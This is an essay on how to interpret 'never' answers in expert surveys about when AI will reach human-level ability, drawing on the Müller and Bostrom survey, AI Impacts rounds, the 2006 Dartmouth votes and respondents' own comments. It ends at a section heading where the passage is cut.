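# What "never" means in expert surveys about AI timelines

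## The four things a "never" answer can mean

An AI timeline survey asks people who work on artificial intelligence to estimate when machines will reach some stated level of ability, usually one comparable to that of human workers. The earliest example listed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Most respondents to such surveys answer with a year or a probability, but some answer "never" by ticking a box with that label, picking the word from a list of time spans, or typing it into a field meant for a number. They use the word for quite different purposes, and a reader cannot tell which from a tick alone.

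Surveys about AI timelines go to different kinds of specialists. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent theirs to about 550 people. Some had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and others had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with a breadth of ability like a person's). The rest were members of the Greek association for AI or among the hundred most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy group as often critical of claims that progress will be easy, and the AGI group as committed to the goal of AGI.

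The largest survey series that repeats the same questions comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes individually to every researcher it can reach who has published at a set of leading AI conferences and journals. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). These respondents know AI research well, but few have any training in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would under-represent the people most inclined to say "never".

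### The milestone and the two question formats

Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they thought it was elusive and likely to provoke resistance among some of the people they hoped to survey. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead and defined it purely by what it does, as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...".

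AI Impacts kept the name HLMI but made the definition more demanding, partly because its researchers feared that earlier respondents had imagined something fairly modest. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, the definition was meant to capture what people commonly mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI". Later rounds use the same definition. The earlier definition and this one differ enough that a researcher could sincerely answer 2050 for machines that match a typical person in most professions and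 "never" for machines that beat human workers at every task.

Survey designers ask about HLMI in two formats. In a fixed-probability question, the respondent receives the probabilities and supplies the dates:

> By what year do you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI exists?

In a fixed-year question, the respondent receives the dates and supplies the probabilities:

> How likely is it that HLMI will exist within 10 years? Within 20? Within 40?

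Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability format. For each of the three percentages, respondents could select any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". AI Impacts uses both formats and assigns each respondent to one at random. In its fixed-probability version, respondents enter a number of years, though some have typed "never" or "infinity" instead. The fixed-year format has no natural place for "never". Someone certain that HLMI will never exist gives the same answer, 0% three times, as someone certain that it will arrive in 2400.

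### Probability of no arrival

A forecast about timing spreads a person's probability over future dates, with some on the 2030s, some on the 2040s, and so on. These portions can add up to less than 100%, because the event may never happen.

Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving before 2050, a 30% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 15% chance of arriving after 2100. These add up to 75%, so the person's probability that HLMI never arrives is 25%. Forecasters also call this the probability mass at infinity. If F(t) is the person's probability that HLMI has arrived by year t, then F(t) never decreases as t increases. It approaches some limit c, and the probability of no arrival is 1 − c.

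This person could give a year for the 10% and 50% dates on Müller and Bostrom's form. The 50% date would fall between 2050 and 2100, because their cumulative probability of HLMI is 30% in 2050 and 60% in 2100. But the total stops at 75%, so their correct answer for the 90% date is "never", even though they think HLMI is more likely than not.

If the answers are sincere, a respondent who names a year for 50% and ticks "never" for 90% puts the probability of no arrival between 10% and 50%. A respondent who ticks "never" even for the 10% date puts that probability at 90% or more. Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so these probabilities should not include the chance that a war or collapse ends research.

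### Four respondents, one box

All of that holds only if the respondent used the box to report a probability. The four people below are invented, but their attitudes come from real remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page where the organisers published comments from respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey. Each has ticked "never" for the 90% date.

Brandt builds robotic hands and has thought about the question on and off for years. She expects machines to take over most human work eventually, but she can imagine several ways in which nobody manages to automate the last part, and she cannot name a date by which she would be 90% sure. Her tick reflects a considered probability. A face-value reading treats the answer as a sincere statement about probability in exactly the sense that the question gives it. A considered "never" can rest on different grounds. One person may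 think HLMI impossible, and another may think it possible but expect that nobody will have the money, the motive or the permission to build it. Pollsters do not always distinguish these grounds. In Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a news report on a 2026 poll of 103 researchers, a few respondents hold that AGI cannot be achieved, while on a separate question a few hold that AI systems will never improve themselves with little human help.

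Lemaire, a philosopher, does not think "most human professions" describes a fixed set of things, because professions change as machines enter them. He also does not think there is a single quantity called intelligence that would let a machine do them all. He ticks "never" because he does not believe in the concept. A chef might likewise say that cookery will never be finished, and nobody would treat that as a forecast. If the survey replaced the definition with a list of fifty named tasks, Lemaire might well give dates for most of them. Müller and Bostrom met a mild case of this. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, although they did respond in the end, and Müller and Bostrom concede that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant.

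Brandt's kind of answer and Lemaire's can be hard to tell apart because respondents may express them in nearly identical words. A respondent might say that human work depends on understanding, and that no program can understand anything. If they mean that a machine will always fail at some of the work, they are making a claim about the event, and their answer belongs with the considered probabilities. If they mean that it makes no sense to speak of a machine "carrying out a profession", however well it performs, they are objecting to the concept.

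Pruitt has worked in AI for thirty years and has watched several rounds of grand promises fail. She sees the questionnaire as an attempt to make superintelligence look like a respectable worry, and she ticks "never" because the form offers no closer way to reject it. This is a protest answer, which expresses an objection to the question, its concepts or its authors rather than a belief about the event. In conversation, she might give machines a decent chance of doing most jobs by the end of the century. Müller and Bostrom made an effort to include people like her. In their invitation letter, they disclosed that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence and urged recipients to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". That is a sensible way to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, but some of the people who accept may use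 the form to object to the survey.

Sato has no opinion about when HLMI will arrive and doubts that anyone can justify one. The form offers a list of years and a "never" box, but no "I don't know" box. Sato chooses "never" because picking a year would imply knowledge that Sato doesn't have. This is a non-committal answer, which stands in for "I don't know" or "I won't guess". Other people with the same attitude skip the question (item non-response) or ignore the whole survey (unit non-response).

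Survey organisers know about Sato's kind of reluctance and try to talk people out of it. On the opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they concede that many of the questions involve substantial uncertainty, but ask respondents to "Please just give us your current best guesses." Grace has also answered the critics who say that AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. She argues that there is no alternative to guessing, because every decision to hurry or to regulate a technology already depends on a guess about the future. That is a good reason to collect guesses, but it does not oblige Sato to have one.

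Real respondents can combine these attitudes. Lemaire may be irritated as well as unpersuaded, and Pruitt may hold a considered view that agrees with her protest. A "never" answer may therefore only partly reflect a belief about HLMI.

### How the same ticks turn into different findings

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 90% date. It would be a mistake to count them as firm sceptics and report that one expert in six believes human-level AI will never come. Even if every one of them were a Brandt, they could sincerely tick that box and still think HLMI more likely than not. If all 28 ticks reflect considered probabilities, the right description is moderate doubt, meaning that 28 experts see at least a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives. A writer who suspects that the group contains many Pruitts and Satos could instead report that 28 people gave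 no usable answer and treat them as missing data.

Researchers have treated "never" answers in different ways. Müller and Bostrom reported the number of "never" ticks but left them out when calculating average dates, as one would with missing data. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, kept such answers in. For the 2023 data, it replaced "never", "infinity" and similar entries with 100,000,000 years, which amounts to taking them at face value.

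If the "never" answers are sincere, leaving them out removes the most doubtful people and makes the remaining experts look surer of an early arrival than the whole group was. If they are protests or refusals to guess, replacing them with a date a hundred million years away assigns those respondents a belief they didn't express. We can't tell from the number 28 which is the case.

Other parts of the survey provide better evidence of what a "never" means, and they are best checked in a certain order. The first is the question itself, because its definition of the milestone, its assumptions and its answer options determine what a sincere "never" would mean. The second is the comments, where some respondents explain their answers. The analyst can then check whether the same person's other answers are consistent with "never", and look at what is known about people who skipped the question or declined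 the survey. Methods that researchers in other fields use to separate protest answers from sincere ones are useful at this point. The decision whether to count a "never" as probability that the milestone will not arrive should come last, because an analyst who makes it first will probably stop looking for the differences between Brandt, Lemaire, Pruitt and Sato. Anyone designing a new survey has an easier task, since they can offer these four respondents different answer options.

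## Reading the question and its answer options

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire had a separate "never" box for each of its three percentages, so a person could tick it for some and not others. The list of years ran to 5000, so somebody who thought HLMI was a thousand years off could give that answer. At least one member of the Greek AI association seems to have given a date about that distant. The group's 90% dates had a median of 2093, a mean of 2292 and a standard deviation of 675 years. Since nobody could pick a year before 2012, a spread that wide requires at least one answer later than 2900. People therefore didn't need to tick "never" to mean "too far away to name", though a few may have done so because ticking a box is quicker than finding 4100 in a list of 2,989 years.

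Whether a respondent should tick "never" can depend on Müller and Bostrom's assumption that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". A researcher might be sure of HLMI as long as civilisation holds together, but see a one-in-five chance that a war ends science for good before anyone builds it. Without the assumption, her eventual chance of HLMI is 80% and she ought to tick "never" at 90%. With it, her chance is 100% and she ought to enter a year for all three probabilities, even though her beliefs are the same.

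Under this assumption, respondents could still sincerely answer "never" because they thought HLMI was impossible, too expensive, or not wanted enough. It is less clear whether an expected legal ban on advanced AI would also justify "never". Chemistry and medicine would carry on under a ban, so "scientific activity" would continue, but an AI researcher could fairly call the ban a major negative disruption. In a 2011 poll of 35 people at a conference, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom used a narrower assumption, that "no global catastrophe halts progress". A ban is not a global catastrophe, so respondents to that poll who expected a ban could have counted it as a reason for HLMI not to arrive.

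Taken literally, the 2012 assumption also has no end date, so researchers have as many undisturbed centuries as they need. That makes a sincere "never" quite a strong claim. Someone who ticks it at 90% thinks there is more than a 10% chance that no amount of time would be enough. Some people do believe that, but others probably pictured the next hundred years or so and ticked the box because HLMI seemed unlikely to arrive in that time.

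### What a tick means at 10%, 50% and 90%

A respondent who answers "never" at one of the three percentages is saying only that they think the probability of HLMI ever arriving is below that percentage. Someone who puts that probability at 89% has to tick "never" for 90%, and so does someone who puts it at zero.

A person's probability can't reach 50% without passing 10%, so anyone who ticks "never" at 10% should also tick it at 50% and 90%, and anyone who ticks it at 50% should also tick it at 90%. Müller and Bostrom counted 2 "never" ticks at 10%, 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%. If everyone answered coherently, 2 people ticked "never" at all three levels, 5 ticked it at only 50% and 90%, and 21 ticked it at only 90%.

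| Answer for 10% | Answer for 50% | Answer for 90% | Eventual chance of HLMI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a year | a year | never | 50% to under 90% | 21 |
| a year | never | never | 10% to under 50% | 5 |
| never | never | never | under 10% | 2 |

On the face-value reading, three quarters of the people who ticked a "never" box thought HLMI was at least as likely as not. Only 2 of the 170 respondents gave an answer close to the ordinary meaning of "never", and even they may have thought HLMI had a 9% chance. Respondents had no way to record certainty that HLMI won't happen, because the lowest column on the form was 10%.

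The question also had no way to record small doubts. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 92% chance of ever arriving would enter a year in all three columns, so their 8% doubt would not appear in the data. A 99% column would very likely have received more "never" ticks than the 28 in the 90% column. The share of experts who answered "never" is 1.2%, 4.1% or 16.5% depending on the column, so anyone who quotes it needs to name the column.

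This breakdown assumes that each person's answers are coherent, and some people's aren't. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report excluding 12 of the 310 people who answered the forecasting questions in their late-2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, because those people's probabilities didn't rise over time. Müller and Bostrom's published counts are column totals, which don't show which ticks belong to the same person. If none of the ticks overlapped, they would come from 37 people instead of 28. This extreme case is implausible, because it would mean that all seven people who ticked "never" at 50% then entered a year at 90%. Müller and Bostrom posted their anonymised raw data, so an analyst can check the exact figure person by person.

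The breakdown also gives a first clue about whether the answers are sincere. Pruitt, who ticks "never" to reject the whole exercise, has little reason to enter 2040 for 10% and 2090 for 50% first. Neither does Lemaire, if he thinks the question has no meaning. Someone who enters two dates and then ticks "never" seems much more likely to be trying to answer. If any of the 28 are protesting, the most likely are the 2 who ticked "never" every time. Sato is harder to rule out, because a person might feel able to guess a 10% date and then balk at the 90% one.

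### The Dartmouth votes of 2006

Six years earlier, a much larger share of an expert audience had answered "never" at AI@50, a conference Dartmouth College held in 2006 to mark 50 years since the workshop that launched the field. Over three days, the participants voted on 39 multiple-choice questions with wireless handsets. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three of the votes, all from the first day.

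| What the audience voted on | Votes | Last dated option | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest that machines will simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 | More than 50 years: 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
| Earliest that we will understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | Within the next 100 years or more: 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |
| Earliest that we will understand the brain's architecture well enough to do so | 110 | More than 50 years: 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) |

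That 41% compares with the 4% who ticked "never" at 50% on Müller and Bostrom's form. The two forms differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that AI researchers became ten times less sceptical in six years.

Each voter pressed one button and gave no probability. A voter might put 45% on machines never getting there, 30% on more than fifty years, and 25% on some earlier date. That voter might well press "never" because it is the most likely single option, despite thinking it more likely than not that machines will get there. Another voter with identical beliefs might look for the middle of the range and press "more than 50 years". The word "earliest" should have led fewer people to choose "never". Read strictly, it means the soonest possible date, and anyone who thinks there is even a small chance of success can name one. But probably few people holding a handset in a conference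 hall read it so strictly.

The last dated option could also matter. "More than 50 years" has no upper limit, so nobody who expected eventual success needed to choose "never", but someone thinking of five centuries might have felt that "never" was closer. The vote on the brain's architecture, held the same day, had the same five options, and only 14% chose "never". If the options alone had pushed people toward "never", they should have done so in both votes.

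Fewer people voted on the architecture question than on human intelligence, 110 against 123. If everyone who voted on architecture also voted on human intelligence, and all 13 missing voters would have chosen "never", the total would be 28 out of 123, or 23%, which is still far short of 41%. The question on the brain's basic operations had 34 fewer voters than the one on human intelligence. Adding all 34 to the 19 who chose "never" would give 43%, so the gap between 41% and 21% might come from who chose to vote.

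The most likely remaining explanation for the difference between 41% and 14% is the subject of the question. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* passes on two warnings from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: that many of the voters were probably college students, and that voters may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. The students can't explain much of the difference, because they were in the hall for both votes, but consciousness might. The phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which Moor (2006) quotes in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*. The proposal was based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The audience was in effect voting on this founding conjecture of the field. A voter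 who thought that machines would lack one thing, such as feeling, understanding or a sense of humour, had grounds to press "never". The same voter could consistently have told Müller and Bostrom that machines would do most human jobs by 2050.

### A poll with no place for "never"

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, graphed the results of a 1972 poll in which sixty-seven computer scientists estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reprint five points from the graph as percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50.

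Those figures add up to 62%, and none of them is for "never". The missing 38% almost certainly gave a timeframe too, rather than thinking human-level machines impossible or declining to guess. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a table, published in 1973 by Oscar Firschein and colleagues, that appears to show the same 1972 poll. In it, 27% expected such machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. These add up to 101%, which is a full set of answers after rounding.

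The reprinted figures are most likely numbers of people with a percentage sign attached. They add up to 62, close to the 63 respondents that AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reports, and 19 and 25 people are 32% and 42% of 60. The match isn't perfect, because the reprint has 18 people at twenty years or less, while 27% of 60 would be 16.

The poll doesn't seem to have offered those computer scientists "never" as an answer. AI Impacts infers from the graph that there were only five options, and Michie mentions no other. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that his article has little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. A respondent who thought the goal impossible could choose "more than 50 years" or leave the question blank. The 42% who chose that option therefore include both people who expected success in, say, 2030 and people who didn't expect it at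 all, so the absence of "never" answers is not evidence that sceptics were rare. Hubert Dreyfus published his sceptical *What Computers Can't Do* in the same year.

### Number fields and typed answers

AI Impacts kept Müller and Bostrom's three percentages but dropped the list of years and the "never" box. On its 2022 form, respondents saw "a 90% probability of HLMI existing?" followed by an empty field and the word "years". The form had no instruction for people who thought the probability would not get that high. It kept the assumption about scientific activity.

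The answer fields are for numbers and "never" isn't offered as an option, so a respondent who puts the eventual chance at 60% has to think of it unprompted when they reach the 90% field. Some did type "never" or "infinity". Others may have entered a very large number, left the field blank, or settled for a number they didn't believe, such as 200. An analyst can recognise a typed "never", but a typed 1,000 could be a real estimate or a way of saying that it won't happen. A 200 looks like any other forecast, so the analyst can't see the respondent's doubt.

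A count of "never" answers on this form therefore probably understates how many people held that view. Those who gave that answer had to go outside the form's options, which suggests some conviction, though they may have been either sure about the event or irritated with the question.

The definition on the form told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so they could not answer "never" merely because employers or customers would refuse to use the machines. But it also required machines to do every task more cheaply than people. Respondents could therefore answer "never" if they thought there was even one task that machines would never be able to do, or would never do more cheaply than people.

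For people they were contacting for the first time, Zhang and colleagues changed the milestone to the point when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. They referred respondents to O*NET, a database of the tasks in current occupations, and told them to ignore work that law or custom reserves for humans. This removes several of the reasons just described. A few tasks that machines can't do no longer matter, cost is no longer a condition, and a respondent like Lemaire can't object that professions keep changing, because the list of tasks is fixed. However, Zhang and colleagues print the assumption that science continues undisturbed only in the wording for people who had already taken part in 2016. A newly contacted researcher who expected a catastrophe therefore had good reason to let that lower their answers.

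Their fixed-probability question again called for a number of years, and they excluded two people who had entered "unintelligible text rather than numeric values". That description doesn't seem to fit the word "never". The results also did not fully reflect the doubts of people who answered in numbers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, a smooth curve that always climbs towards 100%, to each person's three answers. Someone who gave HLMI 5% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 15% within 50, because they doubted that it would ever come, ended up with a curve on which it was certain to come eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is "strictly speaking of course not true" of what respondents believe. They think this assumption partly explains why their combined forecast rises so steeply, and they advise caution about its far end.

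### What a fixed-year question can show

AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues asked some of their respondents for the probability of arrival by given dates. Those answers put a ceiling on the probability of no arrival. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years. A person who gives that answer can put at most 70% on HLMI never arriving. An answer of 95% would lower the ceiling to 5%.

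A fixed-year answer sets no minimum on the probability of no arrival, which could be zero if the whole 70% fell on the year 2100. The format could set a minimum only if one of its dates were "ever". Müller and Bostrom's box does set one, since a "never" at 90% implies a probability of no arrival above 10%, and a year entered there implies 10% or less.

Low answers are easy to misread as "never". In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents were given fixed years, and their median probabilities were 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50. The others were asked for dates, and their medians were 50 years for a 10% chance, 90 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. So at least half of the people who gave a 90% date named one within two centuries, which,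 taken at face value, leaves at most a 10% chance that full automation never happens. Since the two groups came from the same population, the fixed-year group probably gave low percentages more because they expected a long wait than because they thought it would never happen.

Respondents who were asked for dates had no "never" option, so some may have named a distant year only because the form required one. This could also help explain why people in these surveys consistently give later forecasts when they are given dates and asked for probabilities. Doubters can then enter a low probability instead of having to name a year.

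This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears for milestones that hardly anyone thinks impossible. For truck driving, respondents asked for dates gave a median of 20 years for a 90% chance of full automation, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 75% within 20 years. Few respondents can have believed that machines would never drive trucks, since the second group's median for 50 years was 95%. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in 2019 for human-level machine intelligence, and they list its cause as a question for future research.

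## What respondents say in their own words

Müller and Bostrom's form ended with an optional box for a comment of up to 250 words. They told respondents that they might publish the comments, which people could sign or leave anonymous. About 70 of the 170 respondents wrote one. The comments, collected on the PT-AI site, are the closest thing available to an explanation of the 28 "never" ticks at 90%.

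Each comment appears with a name or the word "Anonymous" but no record of how its writer answered the questions. Most commenters don't say whether they expect HLMI at all, and many write about something else, such as who will own the machines. People who fill in an optional comment box probably also have stronger feelings than people who leave it empty. The comments therefore show what reasons these experts had for saying "never", but not how many of the 28 who said it had each reason. An analyst might be able to match a few signed comments to answers in the raw data. Müller and Bostrom describe that data as anonymous except where participants chose to give their names, although the form had promised that answers would be anonymous in any case.

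Four of the comments appear under the names "yes", "Yes" or "if you'd like." Their writers evidently read the name field as a question about whether to publish their names. Experts can misread a simple form, so a few "never" ticks could be mistakes too.

Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that a number of comments concerned the difficulty of formulating good questions, and "much fewer the difficulty of predicting". By a rough count, between fifteen and twenty comments criticise the questions and about ten mention how hard prediction is, with a few doing both. Criticism of the questions is therefore more common, but by less than "much fewer" suggests. Some of it is also minor and gives no reason to tick "never". For example, one person wanted a tick box for machine learning, and another would have preferred words like "high" and "very high" to percentages.

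### The comment that names its own answer

J. Mark Bishop is the only commenter who says what the form led him to answer. He suspects the sample leans towards optimism unless it includes a broad range of people who build AI. He also objects that Müller and Bostrom don't specify what a profession is. Somebody might expect machines to match people in several narrow professions, each on its own, and still deny that a machine could manage most professions at once. In his view, combining many specialised systems would not produce the general ability, which would also take a "holistic" understanding that he cannot seriously imagine a machine reaching by running an algorithm. He cites Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two philosophers known for arguing that programs don't understand anything. He concludes that the definition "forces" him to answer "never" to the question about dates and zero to the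 next one, about superintelligence, even if machines might one day replace military drone pilots.

The definition is only part of Bishop's reason for answering "never", although the word "forces" makes his answer sound like an objection to the concept. He would still have said "never" if Müller and Bostrom had listed the professions, because he doesn't think an algorithm can supply the understanding that joins them. If he came to believe that an algorithm could, his complaint about the word "profession" would give him no reason to say "never", so his answer looks like a considered probability.

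If Bishop ticked the "never" box for all three percentages, as his remark suggests, he was one of only two people who did. Judging by the ticks alone, those two were the respondents most likely to have ticked it in protest. But Müller and Bostrom thank a Mark Bishop for detailed comments on drafts of their paper, and someone who held the survey in contempt would be unlikely to go to that trouble.

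Bishop's answer may also depend on the definition's wording. It describes HLMI as "one that can carry out" most professions, which he reads as a single system. AI Impacts' later definition uses the plural "machines", so a collection of specialists would qualify. That might not change his mind, since he thinks a single job can draw on a person's whole life. His half-joking example is that a good AI researcher also knows all about Tolkien.

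### Doubts about whether it will happen

C. D. Spyropoulos, another signed commenter, expects machines to take over only specific tasks within human professions, such as choosing where to drill for ore. He doesn't believe that a machine based on digital technology will combine the many abilities a person uses. Read quickly, this could be taken as a claim that the event will never happen, but he adds that "a new era might appear" with biological computers, which might act and think more like humans, and that the prospect rather frightens him. Müller and Bostrom's definition doesn't mention what the machine is made of, so Spyropoulos could have entered a distant year without contradicting anything he wrote.

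His reasons also show how a "never" can go out of date. He lists dialogue systems that cover only specific themes among the narrow things machines can do. He was writing in or around 2013, long before chatbots could discuss almost anything, and someone who relied on that example then might answer differently now.

An anonymous commenter doubts that even several machines together could reach "all human capability", and lists abilities from proving theorems to scrambling eggs and putting on a necklace. But the survey asked about most professions, and no profession requires all of these abilities. So this doubt alone doesn't justify answering "never" instead of giving a year, though it would under AI Impacts' definition, which covers every task.

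Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, accepts that computers are already superhuman in many respects, but he doesn't see what incentive there will be to create HLMI with broad powers to act. He can imagine people using machines to inform their decisions while giving them "extremely limited permission to take autonomous actions". Someone who reasons like this could tick "never" while believing that nothing in science or engineering rules HLMI out. An anonymous commenter goes further, in a remark that is part forecast and part wish, and hopes that people will give up their dreams of "an army of robot slaves" as they gave up fantasies of holidays on the moon.

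Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, gives a reason for milder doubt. He calls the computational modelling of the mind "still promising", but thinks that the "unknown unknowns" matter most in judging whether and when HLMI will come. He compares this to David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Kuipers doesn't think Gödel's theorem is itself an obstacle to AI, but uses it to show that obstacles can be unforeseen. Someone convinced by this argument could reasonably enter years for 10% and 50% and tick "never" for 90%, which is probably what 21 of the respondents did. It is not known whether Kuipers was one of them.

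Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complains that most of the questionnaire makes sense only for people who believe HLMI is possible, and "obviously not all of us do". The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Ziemke wanted it to include "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved" and perhaps a stronger option for people convinced that it wouldn't be. The list did include "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but someone can doubt that HLMI will be achieved and still think that neuroscience would contribute the most. He also found it odd that the third and fourth questions made non-believers assume that HLMI will exist. He doesn't complain about the second question, which had the "never" box. That suggests the box gave him a suitable answer, though he doesn't say whether he used it.

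### Objections to the concept

Rolf Pfeifer, an AI and robotics researcher, wasn't sure what "most human professions" means. He wondered whether only performance counts, and what to do about work that humans don't do at all. New professions keep appearing, he wrote, so the whole range of professions will have changed by the time something like HLMI arrives, "if ever". Lemaire, the invented philosopher who rejects the concept, makes much the same complaint. But Pfeifer also said the questions were fun and that he found it extremely hard to go beyond "mere guessing", which is closer to Sato's attitude.

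The same vagueness can also make the target seem easier to reach, so finding the definition unclear doesn't by itself make someone a sceptic. One anonymous respondent asked whether a system programmed for a single profession would qualify. If so, they thought, machines might already have reached the target, depending on how professions are divided. "Most" is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it counts as hundreds of specialisms. Another respondent suggested that a machine combining several narrow techniques might meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

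The fullest rejection of the concept comes from outside the survey. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted by email between 2011 and 2013 for the online forum LessWrong, where he wrote as XiXiDu. He at first asked researchers by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Although Kruel's interviewees were not a representative sample, their reasons appear beside their answers. Most were writing for publication under their own names, which may have made some of them more careful or more combative.

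Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, told Kruel that the question was unanswerable because he didn't accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. He argued that machines are superhuman in some ways and non-human in others, and that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale the way sea level can. But if "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human being or personality, like the computer HAL in *2001*, his answer was "never". He thought such a machine was probably close to technically impossible and of no use, and that nobody needed one because humans are not in short supply.

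In the same reply, Hayes predicted that a self-driving car would probably be a far better driver than any human. His "never" is therefore a forecast about artificial people, not about when machines will do most jobs. If he had ticked "never" on Müller and Bostrom's form with HAL in mind, an analyst who counted that as a forecast about professions would have misread his answer.

In the next set of replies, which Kruel posted as XiXiDu in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, the computer scientist Peter Bentley calls human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase", since all living things have evolved for the same length of time and solve the problems that matter to them. He gives no dates. He also says he agrees with Hayes, so the two replies are not independent evidence of how common the view was.

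Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, had a similar complaint. He said the question should be split into the many components of intelligence, then replaced it with one about when AI will be able to do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. He gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. He no longer objected once the milestone was clear, and Lemaire might not either if given a list of fifty tasks.

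In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, William Uther said that the question wrongly assumed intelligence was one-dimensional, and that it would be much clearer to ask about automating science. On that question, he said humans will always have a role in scientific research, in the way that programme managers now decide what research to do. This comes close to a "never" if the definition requires machines to do every task. Nilsson made the same objection to the wording, but turned out to have a date in mind.

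Kruel later dropped "human-level" and asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A reader remarked that this seemed to have improved the replies a lot. Three people answered the new question in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Pei Wang gave the dates 2020, 2030 and 2050, and J. Storrs Hall gave 2020, 2030 and 2040. But both would probably have given dates under the old wording too, since Wang was trying to build general-purpose AI and Hall had written a book about how it might arrive soon. Paul Cohen gave no dates and saw little reason to think that people want complete, autonomous machine scientists.

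Wang had also commented on Müller and Bostrom's survey, writing that AGI would not necessarily match or surpass human performance in most professions, because a machine's experience would differ from a person's and the two would solve different problems. He still believed AGI was achievable, "but not in the form as many people assume". Depending on how AGI is defined, he could look like one of the field's most confident forecasters or like a doubter.

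*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the term "AGI" has no shared referent. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts, which are terms from politics, art and morality that competent people never stop disagreeing about, even though they aren't confused. According to Gallie, evidence can't settle how to apply these terms because they evaluate as well as describe. If AGI is such a concept, a researcher who refuses to predict when it will arrive may still understand the question.

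This gives Lemaire a good case against any survey that asks about "AGI" without defining it, but a weaker one against Müller and Bostrom, who defined their milestone by what a machine can do. Alan Turing did the same when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game. Such definitions don't remove the difficulty entirely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also cites survey results in which the median date for HLMI is 2047, while full automation of labour doesn't reach even odds until 2116. The two milestones sound nearly alike, since one concerns every task and the other every occupation. Respondents may see a real difference that explains the 69-year gap, or they may not have a firm idea of either milestone.

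Researchers agree to some extent about what intelligence involves. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete survey answers from 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. More than 80% chose each of generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as relevant to their use of the word "intelligence". For most criteria, their choices did not differ significantly by field or occupation.

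Another 86 people left the survey incomplete, and many dropped out just after the background questions, when the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues suggest that even interested researchers may find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence". People also abandon online surveys because they are busy or bored, so the dropouts are weak evidence for that explanation. But if some left because they disliked the concept, their leaving partly explains the agreement among those who stayed.

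### Irritation, and a poll that named Bostrom

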